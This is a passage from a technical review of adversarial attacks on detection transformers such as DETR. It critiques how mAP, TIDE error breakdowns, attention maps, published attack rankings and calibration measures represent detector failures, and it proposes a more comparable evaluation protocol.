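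The ensemble also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose an attack makes DETR miss the dog and report a chair that isn't there, while Faster R-CNN finds the dog and no chair. If the ensemble accepts every box that either detector reports, it keeps both the dog and the false chair. If it accepts only boxes on which both detectors agree, it rejects the chair but loses the dog. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two detectors, so each rule protects against one kind of attack and makes the other easier.

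The suggestion also assumes that the attacker targets only DETR. An attacker who knows about both detectors can add their losses and follow the combined gradient. The attacker may not need to combine the losses, because OSFD images built on Faster R-CNN alone reduced DETR's score almost to zero.

Varying the backbone may help more than varying the rest of the detector. Li, Chen and Hu built attack images on one adversarially trained detector and tested them on the others. The DN-DETR with a ConvNeXt-T backbone scored 36.6 on images built on the Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, and 40.0 on images built on an FCOS with a ResNet-50. The difference was smaller for the DN-DETR with a ResNet-50, which scored about 34 on images from the other two ResNet-50 detectors and 35.3 to 35.9 on images from the three ConvNeXt-T detectors. Li, Chen and Hu point out that earlier ensembles mostly varied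 the detection-specific parts. Pairing DETR-R50 with the Faster R-CNN that Nazeri and colleagues tested would also vary mainly those parts, since both have a ResNet-50 backbone.

A proper test of the ensemble would attack both detectors at once, using separate attacks to hide real objects and to create false detections, and report the score under each rule for resolving disagreements between the detectors. It would also compare the ensemble with a single adversarially trained DN-DETR, which needs no such rule and runs only one network per image.

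## What the accuracy scores show and hide about failures

Most attack results on detection transformers are reported as drops in mAP, but very different failures can produce the same drop. Suppose a detector finds all ten dogs in a set of images when it isn't under attack. One attack hides eight of the dogs. Another hides none but adds 40 false dogs, all with higher confidence than the real ones. A third moves eight of the ten boxes too far to count as correct and leaves the two good boxes with the highest confidence. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, average precision for "dog" is 0.2 in all three cases. Depending on the attack, a car relying on this detector would miss eight dogs, brake for 40 that don't exist, or misjudge where eight dogs are.

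*BadDet+* (2026) studies attacks that plant hidden triggers in detectors during training. It calls mAP a poor proxy for disappearing objects because the score also falls when a detector duplicates, misplaces or mislabels objects.

### Sorting the errors

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) divides a detector's errors into six types, using each box's overlap with the true objects. The table gives its usual cut-offs and the correction for each type.

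| Failure | How TIDE recognises it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the label |
| Misplaced | Right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box onto the object |
| Mislabelled and misplaced | Wrong class, and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the box |
| Duplicated | Right class and place, but a better-scoring box already has the object | Delete the box |
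| Invented | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | No correct box, and no mislabelled or misplaced one either | Remove the object from the count |

Counting the errors of each type would give a false box with a confidence of 0.02 the same importance as one with 0.95. TIDE instead corrects all errors of one type, recalculates average precision and reports the gain:

$$\Delta \mathrm{AP}_{\text{type}} = \mathrm{AP}_{\text{corrected}} - \mathrm{AP}_{\text{original}} .$$

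A large gain for missed objects and a small one for misplaced boxes would mean that an attack mostly makes the detector miss objects. Which type of error matters most depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct the position of a tumour by hand as long as the detector finds it, while a robot needs an accurate position to grasp an object.

TIDE's error types describe only the detector's output, so they don't show what went wrong inside it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that most of TIDE's localisation errors correspond to failures in the part of the detector that assigns classes. In DETR, this could happen if query B has a good box on the bicycle and query C has a poor one. If an attack lowers only B's confidence, and it falls below C's, the poor box ranks first. TIDE then records a localisation error even though neither box has moved.

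### The breakdown of DN-DETR's errors

Nazeri et al., Yahn et al., Lovisotto et al. and Jayasundara et al. do not report a TIDE breakdown for their attacks. Li, Chen and Hu come closest in their study of adversarial training, where they used COCO's analysis tool to compare the errors of DN-DETR, Faster R-CNN and FCOS before and after the class attack. In all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false detections on the background.

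That tool exaggerates both of these error types. It corrects one type after another and keeps each correction in place, whereas TIDE starts from the original output every time. Bolya and colleagues show that keeping the corrections exaggerates whichever types are corrected last, and the tool's last two are background errors and then missed objects.

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a detector finds five of ten dogs, misses the other five, and reports ten dogs that aren't there with higher confidence than the five real ones. Its average precision is 0.17. The table shows how much each type of error appears to lower this score.

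| Method | Invented dogs | Missed dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Each correction starts from the original output (TIDE) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Invented first, then missed (COCO's order) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Missed first, then invented | 0.67 | 0.17 |

By TIDE's measure, the false dog detections lower the accuracy score twice as much as the missed dogs do. COCO's analysis tool makes the missed dogs look worse because it corrects error types in a fixed order, with these two last. Comparing a detector before and after an attack doesn't remove this distortion, because the attack changes how many errors the tool corrects before it reaches these two types.

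Li, Chen and Hu's finding is still plausible. Their example images also show background mistaken for objects, and the class attack raises the loss of empty slots as well as occupied ones. But the attack uses no box loss, so we can infer little from it about how often an attack on the boxes would misplace objects. The breakdown also seems to cover only their adversarially trained detectors, which may fail differently from ordinary ones.

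### Fifty false dogs and a perfect score

Average precision depends only on the order of the boxes by confidence, so it can be perfect even when most of the boxes a user sees are wrong. Suppose a detector finds the one dog in a photograph with a confidence of 0.9, and an attack adds fifty false dogs at 0.6. Average precision is 1.0 because the true box ranks first, but a user who displays every box above 0.5 sees fifty false boxes and one correct one.

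If the false dogs have a confidence of 0.95 instead, average precision falls to 1/51, or about 0.02, although the user sees the same 51 boxes.

An attack that invents objects can therefore succeed completely from the user's point of view without changing mAP. DETR-R50 scores 9.8 mAP under AFOG-F, which invents objects, and 4.5 under AFOG-V, which hides them, but this doesn't show that inventing objects does less harm in use. Judging that would require the number of false boxes per image above a realistic confidence cut-off.

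Bolya and colleagues explain that the calculation also ranks boxes across images, because it collects the boxes of a class from the whole dataset and sorts them together. Suppose a second photograph contains a dog that the detector finds with a confidence of 0.5. The fifty false dogs at 0.6 in the first photograph now rank between the two true ones, and average precision falls from 1.0 to about 0.52. The false boxes would not lower the score if the first photograph were scored alone, but here they rank above a correct detection from the second.

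mAP can also fail to reflect objects that an attack hides. If an attack divided every confidence score by ten, the ranking of detections would stay the same, and therefore so would mAP, but a user with a confidence cut-off of 0.5 would see no detections.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) avoids these problems by testing whether a person wearing an adversarial patch escapes detection at the cut-off normally used for that kind of detector. The cut-off is 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that accept any text as a class name. This measure suits attacks that hide a particular person, but it does not count false objects elsewhere in the image.

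Success rates for relabelling attacks can also be misleading. *BadDet+* notes that a detector can give several predictions for one object, so the original class may remain alongside the new one. In DETR, for example, one query might label a bicycle as a cat while another still labels it as a bicycle.

### Average recall and the robustness score

Nazeri and colleagues report average recall alongside AP. Average recall helps distinguish missed objects from false detections because false boxes rarely lower it. In the example with fifty false dog detections, recall is 1.0 whether their confidence is 0.6 or 0.95.

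The two scores are more informative together. For one class and one threshold, average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which ends at the detector's final recall. Dividing the area by that recall gives the curve's average height, which falls when false boxes rank ahead of true ones. This ratio is only a rough guide when the scores are averaged over many classes and thresholds. The table shows the ratio for Nazeri and colleagues' DETR-R50 results on COCO.

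| Attack | AP | Average recall | AP divided by recall | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.574 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.343 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $c=1$ | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.209 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Their own attack | 0.084 | 0.203 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Under PGD, recall drops to 36% of its clean value, while the average height of the precision-recall curve drops only to 62%. Missed, mislabelled and misplaced objects therefore seem to reduce accuracy more than false boxes that outrank true ones, although both contribute.

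Like average precision, average recall has no confidence cut-off, so it also counts objects that a user would never see.

The last column is the robustness score, which Nazeri and colleagues define as the AP on attacked images divided by the AP on clean ones:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{adv}}}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

For PGD with the smaller step, the ratio is 0.095/0.420, or about 0.23. This ratio makes it easier to compare detectors that start from different scores. It uses only one model's AP, unlike the transfer rate.

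A higher ratio of attacked to clean accuracy doesn't always mean a better detector. Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained one Faster R-CNN that scored 48.4 AP50 on clean images and 18.3 under the class attack, a ratio of 0.38. Another version, whose backbone came from an ordinary detector, scored higher on both, with 58.5 and 19.0. Its ratio is only 0.32 because the improvement was proportionally larger on clean images than under attack. The ratio should therefore be reported alongside both scores.

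### Attention maps as evidence

Several attack studies show maps of the encoder's attention alongside their scores. Nazeri and colleagues do so for a single COCO photograph. The highlighted region covers the whole object in the clean image and shrinks under the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The map is faintest under their own attack. They take this as a sign that their attack affects the predictions most.

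Their AP results don't support that reading in general. On both undilated versions of DETR, PGD with the larger step lowers AP more than their attack does. Either the photograph is unusual or the map's faintness is a poor measure of damage.

Yahn and colleagues make a better comparison because they show a successful attack beside two failed ones, in which the attention keeps its shape. But this is still a correlation in three hand-picked images.

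Averaging attention over the heads, as Jayasundara and colleagues do for DETR, can also make the maps misleading. If each of eight heads attends sharply to a different cell, the average is spread evenly over eight cells and looks much less focused than any single head. An attack that makes the heads attend to different cells could therefore flatten the averaged map even if each head stays sharply focused.

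Better evidence would come from measuring attention in every image instead of in chosen examples, for example as the share of an object's attention that stays inside its own box. A study could then check whether this share falls more for objects the detector loses than for those it keeps, and how much random noise lowers it. To show that the change in attention causes the losses, the study would still need to restore the clean attention and check whether the detector finds the lost objects again.

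### Why the published rankings mislead

Winter and colleagues write that the lack of a standard evaluation makes it nearly impossible to compare attacks or defences thoroughly. A good example is the table in which Yahn and colleagues rank AFOG against earlier attacks. Jayasundara and colleagues reuse this table and add their own attack. The next table lists some of its entries for DETR-R50 and what the attacker could do in each case. OATB is an attack that concentrates on the regions where objects are likely to be.

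| Attack | mAP listed | Change allowed | Steps listed | Access to DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFOG | 4.1 | 8/255 | 10 | Full |
| GARSDC | 6.0 | About 13/255 | Over 3,000 | Queries |
| GHFD | 12.7 | 16/255 | 50 | None |
| Attention-Fool | 21.0 | Visible patch | 10 to 150 | Full |
| OATB | 26.6 | 20/255 | 20 | Probably none |
| EBAD | 34.9 | 10/255 | 10 | Its loss |

Attention-Fool's entry is the most misleading. Its clean score is 53.0 instead of 42.1, and Lovisotto and colleagues optimised its patch for 1,000 steps instead of 10 to 150. With a ResNet-101 backbone, the same attack cut DETR's score from 54.41 to 2.07, or 4% of the clean score, while AFOG cut it from 43.5 to 5.2, or 12%. A table for that backbone would have put Attention-Fool ahead of AFOG, but the two tests would still be too different to rank the attacks.

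The labels for which attacks had access to the victim model are also doubtful. Yahn and colleagues class OATB and EBAD as attacks on the victim model, but the title of the paper that introduced OATB describes it as a transfer-based black-box attack, so it probably had no such access. EBAD builds its images on surrogates, and Yahn and colleagues count it as a victim attack because it also needs the victim's loss. EBAD's score comes from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, where, according to Yahn and colleagues, the attack transferred poorly from a DETR surrogate to a DETR victim. Jayasundara and colleagues nevertheless cite OATB, EBAD and Attention-Fool as evidence that most attacks with access to the victim stay far from collapsing the detector. Attention-Fool also fits that claim poorly, because it came close to collapsing the version with the deeper backbone.

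AFOG's headline advantage has a similar problem, since much of it may come from access to the victim model's gradients. On the detector with a Swin backbone, Yahn and colleagues report an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack, GHFD. AFOG reduces mAP to 7.3, compared with 42.3 for GHFD, but GHFD builds its images on a Faster R-CNN without access to the victim model. A fair comparison would have been with plain PGD on the same losses, which AFOG beats by 15.1% on average in Yahn and colleagues' ablation.

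### Which of DETR's predictions to trust

A detector that makes mistakes under attack would be less dangerous if its confidence also fell. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the chance of being right, so that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) studies calibration in four detection transformers, including Deformable DETR and DINO.

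They found that the queries around an object take on different roles. One query reports the object with a calibrated confidence, and the others push theirs close to zero, even though many of them still have accurate boxes. Bipartite matching rewards this, because only one query can match the object and the rest have "no object" as their target. When it is uncertain which query will get the match, the best strategy is to hedge. If a query has a probability $P$ of being matched, the total probability it should give to real classes is

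$$p^{*} = \frac{P}{P + w(1-P)},$$

where $w$ is the weight of empty slots in the loss, 0.1 in the original DETR. A query with an even chance of a match should therefore report an object with a probability of 0.91, and one with a 10% chance should still report 0.53. The low weight makes a false alarm cheap during training, which favours confident duplicates wherever the model can't settle on one query.

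An attack can make a detector miss a bicycle in two ways that look the same to a user. The detector may still place several boxes accurately around the bicycle but give them very low confidence, in which case it has lost only the label. The damage is more severe if no box remains near the bicycle.

Park and colleagues also show that common scores are poor guides to which predictions to keep. Average precision is highest when nearly all predictions are kept, while the usual calibration errors ignore missed objects and so are lowest when nearly all predictions are discarded. Their alternative, object-level calibration error, is calculated for each true object. The class probabilities of all retained boxes that overlap the object sufficiently are averaged, and the error is the squared distance between that average and the correct answer. An object with no such box gets an error of 1. By this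 measure, the best cut-off is around 0.3 for most of the models they tested and around 0.5 for UP-DETR.

The measure does not capture attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. It excludes boxes that overlap no true object, so fifty false detections of dogs in a photo of an empty lawn would leave it unchanged.

A second proposal estimates how reliable the output for a whole image is. It takes the average confidence of the retained boxes and subtracts a multiple of the average confidence of the discarded ones, since the contrast between them shrinks when the detector's predictions are uncertain. The score's correlation with the image's actual average precision is 0.59 to 0.66 on COCO, but falls to 0.28 to 0.35 on street scenes with added fog.

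Park and colleagues' experiments do not include attacked images. The weaker result in fog is a reason for caution, and an attack, unlike fog, can be designed to raise the detector's confidence. AFOG-F pushes false objects towards full confidence and also raises the confidence of true detections, so it could increase an image's estimated reliability while causing many errors.

### What a comparable study would measure

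For results that others can compare, a study would run every attack itself on the same published models and all 5,000 COCO validation images. It would give the budget on the 0 to 255 colour scale, the number of gradient computations and the attacker's access to the model. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control for whole-image attacks, and a plain grey patch for patch attacks. Defended models would also need small attack steps, since coarse ones made an earlier defence look strong. The study would then report these measurements for clean and attacked images:

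| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AP and average recall, at an IoU of 0.5 and averaged over thresholds | Whether objects are lost or outranked, and how much small shifts matter |
| TIDE's gain for each of the six error types | Which failures lower the score |
| Objects found, missed, mislabelled and misplaced above a fixed cut-off | What happens to the real objects a user should see |
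| False and duplicate boxes per image above the same cut-off | How many objects the attack invents |
| Share of missed objects that still have a well-placed box | Whether the detector has lost the object's label or its location |
| Calibration of the boxes above the cut-off, including false ones | Whether confidence still gives any warning |

The cut-off should be chosen separately for each model, using clean images, because a cut-off of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for every model. Reporting the counts at two or three cut-offs would show whether the conclusions depend on the cut-off.

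Counts are also more useful than average precision when a study tries several attacks on the same detector. Average precision pools the whole dataset, so it can only show which attack gives the lowest overall score. A record for each object also shows how many objects the detector still finds under every attack. If AFOG hides a dog but not a bicycle, and an attack on attention hides the bicycle but not the dog, an attacker who can choose between the two attacks can hide either object.
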